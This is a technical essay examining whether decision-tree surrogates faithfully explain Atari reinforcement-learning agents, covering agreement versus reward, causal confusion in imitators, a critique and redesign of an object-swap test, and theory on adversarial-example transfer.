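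A less extreme agent can also be easy to predict. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that Qian and colleagues trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, used only four of the nine available actions. One branch of its tree, reached after three comparisons, contains 76,141 states, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7% of them. The branch may well reflect a real regularity in the agent's behaviour, but judging how much the three comparisons contributed requires knowing how often the agent took action 7 in the other states.

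### Agreement and playing strength

How often a surrogate chooses the same action as an agent doesn't always predict how well the surrogate plays. Qian and Zhao found examples of this in the earlier version of this method, which they call SILVER with RL-guided labelling. In Road Runner, their decision tree chose the same action as a DQN agent in only 54.7% of states, yet earned more reward than the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, their logistic regression agreed with a PPO agent in 82.9% of states but played badly.

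ReShap shows the same mismatch within a single game, Lunar Lander. The decision tree agreed with a DQN agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's reward, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's reward. This is possible because agreement counts every state equally, while the outcome of a landing may depend on a few of them. For example, a wrong thrust just above the ground counts the same as a harmless one high up. The surrogate's mistakes can also take it into situations that the agent never reached.

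Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for replacing the agent with a simpler model, but agreement should come first when the goal is to explain the agent. The Road Runner tree chose a different action from the agent in 45.3% of states, so its rules describe a different policy, even if the tree scores higher.

### Right answers from the wrong feature

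A surrogate can agree with the agent far more often than the baseline does and still rely on a different feature. Suppose a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle while its surrogate follows the ball. If these two rules call for different moves on 1% of the screens in ordinary play, the surrogate will agree with the agent on the other 99%. In general, two rules that choose different moves on a share d of the test screens have an agreement of 1 − d, whatever features they use.

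Researchers who train imitators, models that learn a task by copying an expert, have repeatedly found that a model can predict the expert's actions well and still perform the task badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video of the dashboard and the road may learn to brake only when the light is on. The light and the braking occur together in the video, so the network predicts the recorded driving well. But it drives badly, because the light stays off until the car is already braking.

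They then created the same situation in Atari. They recorded an expert agent and printed its previous action as a small digit on each screen. They trained one imitator on these screens and another, with the same architecture, on the normal ones. In Pong, the imitator trained with the digit predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other imitator, but earned less reward when it played.

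de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One imitator saw the car's recent path and the other didn't:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

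Of the two imitators, the one that predicted more accurately on recordings drove only about half as far and collided almost twice as often.

Closer analysis of the recordings may not help either. De Haan and colleagues show this in Mountain Car, where the agent rocks a car back and forth to get it up a hill. They measured how many bits of information each input carries about the expert's action. The two inputs the expert uses carry 0.377 and 0.707 bits, while the previous action, which it doesn't use, carries 0.654. A learner that ranked the inputs by this measure would put the previous action ahead of one of the true causes. The standard remedy is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. In this game, those largely determine the present state, so all three inputs add less than 0.03 bits and the true causes look irrelevant too.

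The researchers in these experiments added the misleading input themselves, but *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) found one already present in Pong, the score display. The paper reports that imitators trained on the normal screen played badly whether or not the score was visible, while those trained with the score covered coped with both. It proposes hiding randomly chosen objects during training so that the imitator can't depend too heavily on any one of them. With the previous action printed on the screen, this raised the average Pong score from 3.2 to 14.2. In Breakout, however, the score fell from 5.7 to 4.2.

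Sieusahai and Guzdial's trees could make the same mistake, because their input sprites include the score digits. When episodes are nearly identical, the score also shows roughly how far the game has progressed, which would help a tree that relies on memorization. Nobody has checked whether the trees use the score this way.

Researchers usually notice when an imitator relies on the wrong feature, because it plays badly. Sieusahai and Guzdial's surrogate never plays, and all its test screens come from the agent's own games, where a misleading feature is as useful as it was in training. Testing on new episodes can reveal that a tree has memorised particular screens, but not that it relies on a correlation that holds in every episode.

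Interventions can show which inputs an expert relies on. For example, de Haan and colleagues point out that switching the brake light on and off while watching the driver would show that the driver doesn't react to it. They prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, a learner that matches the expert for every possible setting of the inputs must depend on the same inputs as the expert.

One practical method trains a single network to act with different subsets of its inputs hidden, then lets it play with various subsets to find which inputs lead to high rewards. In Pong, researchers first compressed each screen into 30 numbers. The search then kept the numbers that encoded the ball and paddles and rejected those that encoded the printed digit. Experiments like this are difficult with a human driver, who can't safely face every situation a learner might get into, but much easier with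 a trained agent, because researchers can show it as many altered screens as they like.

### Copying the last action

A model is especially likely to rely wrongly on the previous action, because actions tend to repeat from one step to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A model that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every step correctly except the switch from brake to accelerator, so if it controlled the car, the car would never leave the light.

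Wen and colleagues looked for such copying in six simulated robot tasks. Their imitators received the two most recent observations, from which they could work out the last action. For each task, the researchers trained one small network to predict the expert's next action from its previous nine, and another to do the same for the imitator. The imitator's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the average squared error was almost 40 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert. Imitators tended to do worst relative to the expert in the tasks where this difference was largest. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

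Sieusahai and Guzdial gave their sticky-action surrogates the agent's last action as a direct input, because the agent can infer something about that action from its four stacked frames. But this makes it very easy for a surrogate to copy the last action. If an agent holds each action for six steps on average, repeating the last action is right on five screens out of six, or 83%. The Pong surrogate with sticky actions reached 82.4%. How long the Pong agent held its actions is unknown, so this doesn't show that the surrogate was copying, but its reported agreement could be no better than that of always repeating the last action.

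The agent and the surrogate are also more likely to rely on different information because they were trained differently. The agent learned from reward, so repeating an action helped only when the action was useful in the game. The surrogate learned to predict the agent, so copying the last action gave a correct prediction whenever the agent repeated that action. In a game where the agent rarely switches actions, the surrogate could base most of its predictions on the last action even if the agent makes a new decision on every screen.

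A better test would measure agreement separately on the screens where the agent changes its action. A surrogate that only repeats the agent's last action would score 0% on these screens, however high its overall agreement. Sieusahai and Guzdial could also have fitted the same trees without the last action as an input, to see how much agreement fell.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute this explanation of the imitators' failure in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). They argue that de Haan and colleagues were wrong to blame a hidden causal factor, because the learner could see every relevant variable in those experiments. In their view, ordinary imitation would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model capable of representing the expert. They attribute the failure to feedback, in which the imitator's mistakes affect its next inputs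 and build up, the problem DAgger was designed to solve. They also found that plain imitation did very well on several standard benchmarks, which they consider too easy to reveal the problem.

This is a good objection to the causal diagnosis, but it doesn't make action agreement a good test of shared features. Spencer and colleagues need data that cover every situation, and ordinary Pong logs contain almost no screens where the opponent's paddle is far from the ball's height.

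Later work suggests that copying depends on the type of model. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared two kinds of robot imitator on three simulated tasks. Regression policies, which output a movement directly, depended on their past actions more than the human demonstrators did. In diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a movement, the link between successive actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues strengthened this link by training the policies to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that this training doesn't always work, and attributes part of the original improvement to a different step, in which the researchers froze the image-processing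 part of the network before training the rest.

Training also affects how much a model relies on the past. *WorldToken* (2026) describes robot imitators trained with the last ten time steps as input. When the researchers gave these imitators only the latest step, they succeeded 27.87% of the time. Imitators trained on a single step succeeded 47.22% of the time under the same conditions. The first group had evidently come to depend on history more than the task required. None of these models is a decision tree or an Atari agent, but the results make it hard to assume that models with different designs and training will use the past in the same way.

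### Surrogates that hide a feature

Somebody could also put the wrong feature into a surrogate on purpose. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants partly because of their ethnicity, and other details on the form predict ethnicity correctly for 95% of applicants. The lender could leave ethnicity out of the surrogate's inputs and fit a decision tree that predicts the model's decisions from the other details. If the tree uses those details as a stand-in for ethnicity and copies everything else correctly, it will agree with the model in at least 95% of cases, even though ethnicity appears nowhere in the tree.

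Researchers call this fairwashing. Rudin's COMPAS example is the reverse, because there the surrogate used race and the original model may not have. The lender could also fit hundreds of equally accurate trees and publish the one with the most acceptable rules. Either way, the agreement figure would be correct, and an outsider who knew only that figure and the tree couldn't detect the omission.

The same thing can happen without intent to deceive, as with a Pong tree that has no input for the opponent's paddle. High agreement between the tree and the agent would then seem to confirm an explanation that leaves out the paddle, even though the designer's choice of inputs made that omission inevitable.

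The tree a paper prints may also be simpler than the one whose agreement was measured. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels of comparisons, but they measured agreement and reward on the full trees. Sieusahai and Guzdial also print three levels of their Breakout tree, but the 92.3% agreement they report is for the full tree. A three-level tree has at most eight leaves, so it can be much less accurate. Cutting the tree loses little accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man branch where the agent took the same action 99.7% of the time, but the loss could be large elsewhere, so each printed tree needs its own agreement figure.

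Even a simplified model that matches the agent perfectly may do so only on familiar inputs. The taxi networks of Gross and colleagues, for example, agreed until the shift grew longer. It would therefore be far more informative to test the model on a few hundred screens where following the ball and following the opponent's paddle lead to different moves than on another million frames of ordinary Pong, which would add little to the existing accuracy results.

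## The object-swap test on thirteen Atari games

Sieusahai and Guzdial had no way to match a tree's thresholds to a network's weights, so they compared their surrogate with the agent indirectly. They replaced the objects that most affected the surrogate's output and recorded whether the agent's action changed.

### Building a swap

This test used an ensemble of 100 trees, fitted with LightGBM, instead of the single readable tree. LightGBM is a library that adds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The ensemble gives graded probabilities, so the experimenter can rank edits by how far they lower the predicted probability, whereas a fully grown single tree would only show whether an edit changed the prediction.

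For each screen, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Score each sprite by the highest Shapley value of any of its features for the predicted action.
2. Select the top 10% of sprites.
3. In each tree, follow every path through the first three levels of splits. Three yes-or-no splits divide the logged screens into 2³ = 8 groups. Draw one screen from each group, which gives 8 × 100 = 800 donor screens.
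4. For each donor, copy its values for the selected sprites into the original screen and leave everything else alone.
5. Of these 800 candidates, keep the one that most lowers the ensemble's probability for its original prediction.
6. Show that screen to the agent and record whether its action changes.

In the invented Pong screen from earlier, the ball is at row 53, the agent's paddle is at row 51, and the agent is moving down. In this example, the ball has the highest Shapley value. One donor screen has the ball at row 20, and copying that ball into the original screen lowers the ensemble's probability for "down" from 0.90 to 0.05. If no other candidate lowers it further, the agent receives the edited screen, and any action other than "down" counts as a change.

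The opponent's paddle is still at row 55 in the altered screen, level with where the ball used to be. An agent that lines up with the opponent would keep moving down, while an agent that follows the ball would move up. So a swap that moves only one of the two objects can show which one the agent is following, which ordinary Pong can't.

The rule for selecting sprites is vague for a game as simple as Pong. Delfosse and colleagues count five objects in it, three that move and two scores, so the top 10% is half an object. Sieusahai and Guzdial presumably rounded up to one, but they don't say so, and they don't report which objects they swapped in any game.

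### The results

Sieusahai and Guzdial applied the procedure to 200 states per game. The table shows how often the agent's action changed, how many actions were available, and how often the action would change for an agent that picks at random.

| Game | Change rate (%) | Actions | Random agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 94.6 | 9 | 88.9 |
| Pong | 92.8 | 6 | 83.3 |
| Breakout | 92.5 | 4 | 75.0 |
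| Boxing | 86.0 | 18 | 94.4 |
| Seaquest | 76.8 | 18 | 94.4 |
| Qbert | 74.1 | 6 | 83.3 |
| Kung Fu Master | 73.6 | 14 | 92.9 |
| Space Invaders | 70.0 | 6 | 83.3 |
| Star Gunner | 69.2 | 18 | 94.4 |
| Demon Attack | 62.7 | 6 | 83.3 |
| Atlantis | 54.8 | 4 | 75.0 |
| Gopher | 46.8 | 8 | 87.5 |
| Asterix | 40.6 | 9 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 71.9 | | 86.5 |

Sieusahai and Guzdial compare the 72% average to a correlation and conclude that the surrogate and the agent are strongly aligned. They find this surprising because the surrogate is much smaller and simpler than a Rainbow network. The rate also stayed high in complex games where the surrogate predicted less accurately, and they take this as a sign that the surrogate still found the objects that matter.

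This reading has reasonable support. Every swap was built without using the agent, so the screens couldn't have been chosen because they happened to affect it. If the surrogate had relied on the score digits and the agent on the ball, replacing the digits might well have had no effect on the agent, and a change rate near zero would have been strong evidence against the surrogate. The swapped values also come from real play, which makes the altered screens less artificial than ones with random noise.

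But a change rate isn't a correlation. A correlation also depends on what happens when the surrogate's prediction stays the same, and the test has no such cases. Suppose that 200 edits flip the surrogate and the agent changes on 144 of them, which is 72%. Now add 200 edits that leave the surrogate's prediction alone. For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is

$$\varphi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

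where a and b are the numbers of flipping edits on which the agent changes and doesn't change, and c and d are the same numbers for the other edits. If the agent changes on 140 of the other edits, the correlation is 0.02. If it changes on only 20 of them, it is 0.63. The same 72% fits both.

It is also unclear how many states the percentages cover. With 200 states, every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%, but only the rates for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing are. Sieusahai and Guzdial write that they "considered only the (state, action) pairs", which seems to be missing a condition. They may have dropped states where the chosen swap weakened the surrogate's prediction without changing it. If they kept those states, some of the cases where the agent didn't change its action may be ones where the surrogate's preferred action didn't change either.

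### What a confused agent would score

If an altered screen made the agent pick one of its n actions uniformly at random, its action would change with probability 1 − 1/n. That is 75% with four actions, 83% with six and 94% with 18.

These figures depend on how many actions each agent had. An Atari joystick has nine positions and a fire button that is either pressed or not, which makes 18 actions. Farebrother and Castro (2024), in *CALE*, list the smaller set that each game needs, and the table uses their counts. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), most software libraries use the smaller sets by default.

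Sieusahai and Guzdial don't state which action sets they used, but their printed Breakout tree labels moving right as action 2 and moving left as action 3. In the full numbering, given in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, 2 means up, 3 means right and 4 means left. Removing "up", which does nothing in Breakout, shifts right to 2 and left to 3, so the Breakout agent almost certainly had the smaller set. The other agents probably did too. If they had all 18 actions, the random figure would be 94.4% in every game, and only Ms. Pac-Man would exceed it, by 0.2 points.

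With the smaller sets, the real agents changed their action more often than a random agent in Breakout, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and less often in the other ten games. The swaps probably still had some effect in those ten, even in Asterix, where the rate was 40.6%, because an agent that always takes its highest-valued action changes it only when the screen changes. The comparison with a random agent shows that confusion alone could produce a rate of 72%.

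Nor does a rate above the random figure rule out confusion. Let pₐ be the share of the original screens on which the agent takes action a, and qₐ its share of the altered ones. If the new action has nothing to do with the old one, the expected change rate is

$$1-\sum_a p_a q_a$$

A random agent has qₐ = 1/n for every action, which again gives 1 − 1/n. But a confused agent might fall back on one default action. If a Ms. Pac-Man agent normally takes that action on 5.4% of screens and takes it on every altered one, its change rate is 94.6%, the highest in the table, even though the agent responds only to the fact that the altered screen looks odd.

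The expected rate can also be far lower than 1 − 1/n. An agent that takes one action on 85% of screens and another on 15%, and does so in the same proportions on altered screens, would change its action by chance only 25.5% of the time, so 40.6% would be well above chance. The expected rate would be zero for an agent that takes the same action on every screen, like the Ms. Pac-Man agent that Qian and colleagues trained with A2C. The right baseline therefore depends on how often each agent took each action before and after the swaps, which Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report.

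The change rates don't look like those of agents choosing uniformly at random, which should be higher in games with more actions. The rank correlation between change rate and number of actions is only about 0.06. Atlantis and Breakout both have four actions, but their rates are 54.8% and 92.5%. Such large differences may come from the features that the surrogate found, or from how easily unfamiliar screens disturb each agent.

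### Changes that make no difference to the game

The test counts any new action as a change, even when it has the same effect as the old one. Pong's six actions are no movement, right and left, each with or without the fire button. During a rally, the button doesn't affect the paddle's movement. An agent that picks among the six at random changes its action 83% of the time but its movement only 67% of the time, so a fifth of its action changes leave the movement the same. An agent could reach 100% by switching to the equivalent action on every screen while moving its paddle as before.

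In other games, the overlap changes during play. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) gives two examples from games in the swap test. In Qbert, input has no effect for a number of frames while the character jumps, and in Space Invaders, the fire button does nothing while the player's previous shot is still in the air.

At such moments the agent gains nothing by preferring one action, so training tends to bring its estimates for all of them closer together, and a small disturbance can then change which one it chooses. The test does not exclude these screens, even though a change of action on them reveals the least about the agent's reasons.

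Nelson also measured how often the choice of action matters, by listing the first million distinct states a player could reach in each game and estimating how many new states follow from each one on average. Boxing, with 18 actions, averages 3.92 new states. The other twelve games in the swap test average below 1.5, and Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, averages 1.03.

These averages overstate the problem for the swap test. Nelson's figures cover single frames near the start of a game, while Sieusahai and Guzdial's agents make one choice for every four frames, which gives an action more time to have an effect. Nelson also counts a state only once if several routes lead to it. The averages therefore can't be used to correct the change rates, but they suggest that many of the recorded changes may have made no immediate difference, and that this is less likely in Boxing than in the other games.

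### Change rate and accuracy

If the change rate measures how well a surrogate has captured its agent, more accurate surrogates should have higher rates. We can check this in the next table, which ranks the thirteen games by change rate and by the surrogate's agreement with the agent on new episodes without sticky actions. Rank 1 is the highest.

| Game | Rank by change rate | Rank by agreement | Squared difference |
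|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| Pong | 2 | 11 | 81 |
| Breakout | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Boxing | 4 | 13 | 81 |
| Seaquest | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Qbert | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Kung Fu Master | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Space Invaders | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| Star Gunner | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Demon Attack | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Atlantis | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Gopher | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Asterix | 13 | 9 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 350. With 13 games, Spearman's rank correlation is

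$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 350}{13\times(13^2-1)}=1-\frac{2100}{2184}\approx 0.04$$

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. Using the five-fold agreement figures instead gives a correlation of 0.08. The data provide no evidence that the two measures are related, but thirteen games are too few to settle the question, since a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6 could easily produce a result like this.

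A surrogate can predict an agent accurately while relying on different features, so this doesn't show that the change rate is the faulty measure. But it makes the high rates in difficult games harder to interpret. Boxing has the lowest agreement, 58.0% on new episodes, and a change rate of 86.0%. Sieusahai and Guzdial would say that the surrogate found the right objects even though it often predicted the wrong action. That is possible, because the surrogate had no inputs for the boxers' relative position and could identify the boxers as important without being able to predict how the agent would respond to them.

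But the boxers obviously matter in Boxing, since almost nothing else moves. If a surrogate picked a boxer, swapping it would probably disturb the agent, even if the surrogate had learned nothing else about the agent's policy. The same applies to Breakout, where the top of the printed tree is mostly about the paddle. If a swap moves the paddle to the other side of the screen, any agent that can see its own paddle has a reason to act differently. The test would then show that the agent and the tree both depend on the paddle, which is unsurprising, but not that they use its position in the same way.

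The choice of test states may have helped too. All of them came from the episode that began with 24 steps of doing nothing, one of the 25 episodes that Sieusahai and Guzdial used to fit their surrogates. The Boxing surrogate could have predicted the agent well on these screens by memorising them, even though it did badly on new ones. The states are also likely to resemble one another. If they were consecutive, 200 decisions at four frames each would cover only about 13 seconds of play.

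### What the swaps leave open

The most serious gap is that Sieusahai and Guzdial had no other swaps for comparison. They didn't swap objects unimportant to the surrogate's prediction, or swap objects at random. For each screen, they already had a useful comparison in the 799 candidates they rejected. These contain the same selected objects, also copied from real screens, but most of them lower the surrogate's prediction by less. If the agent changed its choice just as often on a randomly chosen reject, the surrogate would have identified an object that matters but not how the object's position affects that choice.

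They also didn't check whether the agent's new action was the one that the surrogate now predicted.

Some altered screens may show scenes that the game could never produce. Copying Ms. Pac-Man's position from one screen to another can put her on top of a ghost. In Demon Attack, each enemy consists of several sprites, so a swap could move one piece and leave the rest behind. In Breakout, if the original screen contains the merged ball-and-paddle sprite and the donor screen doesn't, the swap might remove both objects. Sieusahai and Guzdial don't explain how they handled an object that appears in only one of the two screens.

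The paper also doesn't explain how the edited numbers were turned back into images. The surrogate receives the ball's velocity as a number, but the agent has to work it out from four stacked frames. Suppose a swap puts the ball at column 44, row 20, moving two columns right and one row up per frame. The three earlier frames must then show the ball at (42, 21), (40, 22) and (38, 23). If the experimenter edits only the latest frame, the agent instead sees a ball that travelled down the screen and then jumped 30-odd rows, so the surrogate and the agent would be responding to different events.

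Finally, the test alters only the objects that are important to the surrogate, so it can't find objects that matter only to the agent. For example, if a Pong surrogate didn't have the opponent's paddle as an input, the test would never swap that paddle. The surrogate could still reach a change rate of 100% if the test moved only the ball, even if the agent relied just as much on the opponent's paddle.

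### A repaired test

The missing comparisons are easy to add. In the invented Pong screen, the ball is just below the agent's paddle. Moving the ball up by 33 rows puts it above the paddle, so a surrogate that follows the ball should switch from "down" to "up". Moving it down by 33 rows disturbs the screen about as much but leaves "down" as the right answer. Three kinds of agent would respond differently:

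| Edit | Agent follows the ball | Agent follows the opponent | Unfamiliar screens confuse the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the screen, move nothing | Same action | Same action | Same action |
| Move the ball up 33 rows | Changes | Same action | Usually changes |
| Move the ball down 33 rows | Same action | Same action | Usually changes |
| Move the opponent up 33 rows | Same action | Changes | Usually changes |

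The 2021 test has only the second row, where the confused agent looks much like the one that follows the ball. A full version could go as follows:

1. **Fix the surrogate.** Test the same tree that readers will see as the explanation. An ensemble with similar accuracy may rely on different features.

2. **Choose new states.** Use sticky actions to make the episodes differ, and take one state from each of 200 episodes that played no part in fitting the tree. The states are then close to independent. Report the size of the action set, as the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* also recommends, and how often the agent takes each action.

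3. **Group equivalent actions.** Save the game at each chosen state, play every action for four frames from that point, and compare the results. Nelson defines the state of an Atari game as its 128 bytes of memory plus, in a few games, the position of the paddle controller. If two actions lead to the same state, count them as one. If every action leads to the same state, discard the screen and draw another.

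4. **Make matched edits.** For each state, prepare the four kinds of edit in the table. One moves an important object so that the tree's prediction changes. Another moves the same object about as far without changing the prediction, and a third moves an object that the tree ignores. The last redraws the screen with nothing moved, which shows how often the drawing process changes the agent's action. It also reveals any randomness in the agent itself, since Rainbow explores by adding noise to its weights.

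5. **Let the game draw the screens.** The OCAtari software of Delfosse and colleagues can write to the game's memory, and it keeps the last four frames in the format that agents like Rainbow receive. Shift the ball by 33 rows in all four frames, so that its speed and direction stay the same. Discard scenes in which objects overlap or sit inside walls, and apply the same rule to every kind of edit.

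6. **Show every version to the agent.** Record its new action and whether it matches the tree's new prediction. Sieusahai and Guzdial regret that Rainbow offers no measure of confidence that would show a partial effect. But Rainbow does estimate the future reward for each action, so the experimenter can record how far the original action's lead over the others shrinks.

7. **Compare the edits state by state.** Suppose that in 60 states the agent changes when the edit flips the tree but not when the matched edit leaves the tree's prediction alone, and that in 10 states the reverse happens. If flipping the tree made no difference, each of these 70 states would be equally likely to fall either way, and a split as uneven as 60 to 10 would occur by chance far less than once in a million tests.

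8. **Run the search in reverse.** *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining an agent's decisions without looking inside it, searches for the smallest change to a state s₀ that changes the action chosen by the policy π:

$$s^*\in\underset{s'\,:\,\pi(s')\neq\pi(s_0)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(s',s_0)$$

Here d measures the distance between two states. The experimenter would run the tree on s\* and check whether its prediction also changes. If the agent follows the opponent's paddle, the search should often return screens where that paddle has moved, and the prediction of a tree that doesn't take the paddle's position as input will stay the same.

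The editing in step 5 is the hardest part. Blüml and colleagues explain that the games' source code isn't public, so researchers have to alter the games through memory. *HackAtari* (2024) describes how to do this at every step of a running game, such as by overwriting memory cells 77 to 86 to change the colours of the cars in one game. But Pong and Breakout read the position of the player's paddle controller from outside the memory, and Nelson had to modify the standard software to access it. Writing a new position for the agent's paddle into memory may therefore not be enough to move it. The ball and Pong's opponent don't have this problem.

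*JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games as editable code with pixel-compatible screens, so an experimenter can change an object directly instead of searching for the right bytes. Before using it to test an agent trained on the original game, the experimenter should check that the agent chooses the same actions on matching, unedited screens from both versions.

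## What theory says transfer can and cannot show

Good controls would make a change rate more reliable, but they don't explain why transfer should be related to shared features. Most theory on that question comes from work on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "ship". Adversarial inputs for these networks are usually made with faint changes across the whole picture, whereas the object-swap test moves whole objects, so not every result applies to it.

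### Predictive but fragile features

The main argument linking transfer to shared features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the pixels, called a perturbation. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier learns anything that helps it predict. Two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a shared pattern fools both.

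The definition is simplest with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, and fragile if the worst small perturbation δ turns that correlation around:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture until a trained network assigned it to the next class in a fixed order, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "frog", and a person would call every label wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the normal pictures. If the perturbations had been meaningless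 noise, the new network should have learned to call dogs frogs and scored close to zero.

That is roughly what happened in a control that used perturbations from a network trained to resist them. The new network scored 5.8% on the normal labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

In another version, each picture received a random new class, and accuracy rose to 63.3%. This higher figure is weaker evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a perturbation towards a random class can slightly strengthen visible features of that class, and the new network might learn from those. In the version with shifted classes, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so they can only lower accuracy.

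The evidence on transfer itself is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. When the same designs were trained normally, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial pictures. The same trend appeared when they counted only attacks that made the second network choose the intended class. This fits the idea that networks are fooled through the features they share, but five designs can't show how much transfer a given amount of sharing produces.

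Even if the account is right, it gives little support to a test of readable surrogates. The shared features would be pixel patterns that nobody can name, and Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of models that rely on such patterns can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A tree that takes sprite positions and velocities as input doesn't receive these patterns, so if an edit transfers from the tree to the agent, it must be for some other reason.

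### Adversarial inputs that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial inputs can also exploit quirks of a single network. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained for the same task from different random starting weights. It searches for a perturbed picture x that f assigns to a chosen wrong class while the other ten still get it right, by minimising

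$$L(f,x,\text{wrong class})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,\text{true class})$$

where L is small when a network gives the stated class a high probability. Nakkiran then tried the pictures on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search:

| Limit on the perturbation | Search | Fools f | Fools the new network into the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to any one pixel | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% |
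| Change to any one pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Total change | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Total change | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The relabelling experiment also failed with Nakkiran's pictures. Under the limit on total change, a network trained on them scored 2.8% on the normal test, compared with 33.2% for one trained on standard adversarial pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial inputs exploit useful features, and that the result strengthens the link with transfer because the pictures that don't transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing. That is a fair reading. But all the networks in the table have the same design and learned from the same pictures, yet transfer is 82.5% or 1.7% depending on how the experimenter searched. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two models use different features,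 unless the search could have found shared ones.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A large network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the examples, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture, so the fragility came from memorising the errors.

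A fully grown decision tree also memorises its training examples, so some edits will change its prediction only because they cross a threshold it learned from one unusual screen. If such an edit doesn't affect the agent, the tree is wrong about that edit, but its main rules may still be right.

### Why accurate models have weak points in common

Transfer can also be possible without any similarity in how two models work. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove this for images that a smooth function g produces from a list of random numbers z. The numbers follow a normal distribution, and changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most ω(t). Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and that no class, even after adding δ to its share, makes up more than half of them. Then the share of images for which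 a single perturbation of size η or less changes both outputs is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}-2\delta$$

For example, if a change of one unit in z changes the image by at most one unit, then ω⁻¹(η) = η, and the middle term is 0.17 when η = 2. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, the last term is 0.10, and at least 73% of images have a shared perturbation. If z consists of 100 random numbers and images are scaled to the same average size as z, a typical image has a size of about 10, so the perturbation is a fifth as large as the image.

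The 2δ comes from the way Fawzi and colleagues count images. They take one class at a time, say "cat", and collect every image that at least one classifier calls a cat. They show that most of these lie close to an image that neither classifier calls a cat. They discard the images that only one classifier calls a cat, because moving to the nearby image changes both outputs only if both classifiers called the original a cat. An image that one classifier calls a cat and the other a dog is discarded twice, once under "cat" and once under "dog", so a disagreement rate of δ means subtracting 2δ.

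For a surrogate, δ is one minus the action agreement. If game screens meet the theorem's assumptions, a surrogate that agrees with the agent 95% of the time must share many perturbations with it, whatever features either one uses. (The theorem doesn't cover an agent that takes one action on 85% of screens, because that action is too common.)

The theorem weakens the swap test less than it seems to, because it guarantees only that a shared perturbation exists. An experimenter who searches for edits that flip the surrogate may find different ones. The perturbed image in the proof is another image that g could have produced. In Pong, that would be another normal screen, perhaps from a little later in the rally, with the ball and the opponent's paddle in new places. Two good players should both change their action there. The theorem gives only a loose bound on how far away such screens are. In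 a test on photographs of house numbers, the corresponding bound for a single classifier was about ten times the size of the perturbations that sufficed.

### Accurate models that don't fool each other

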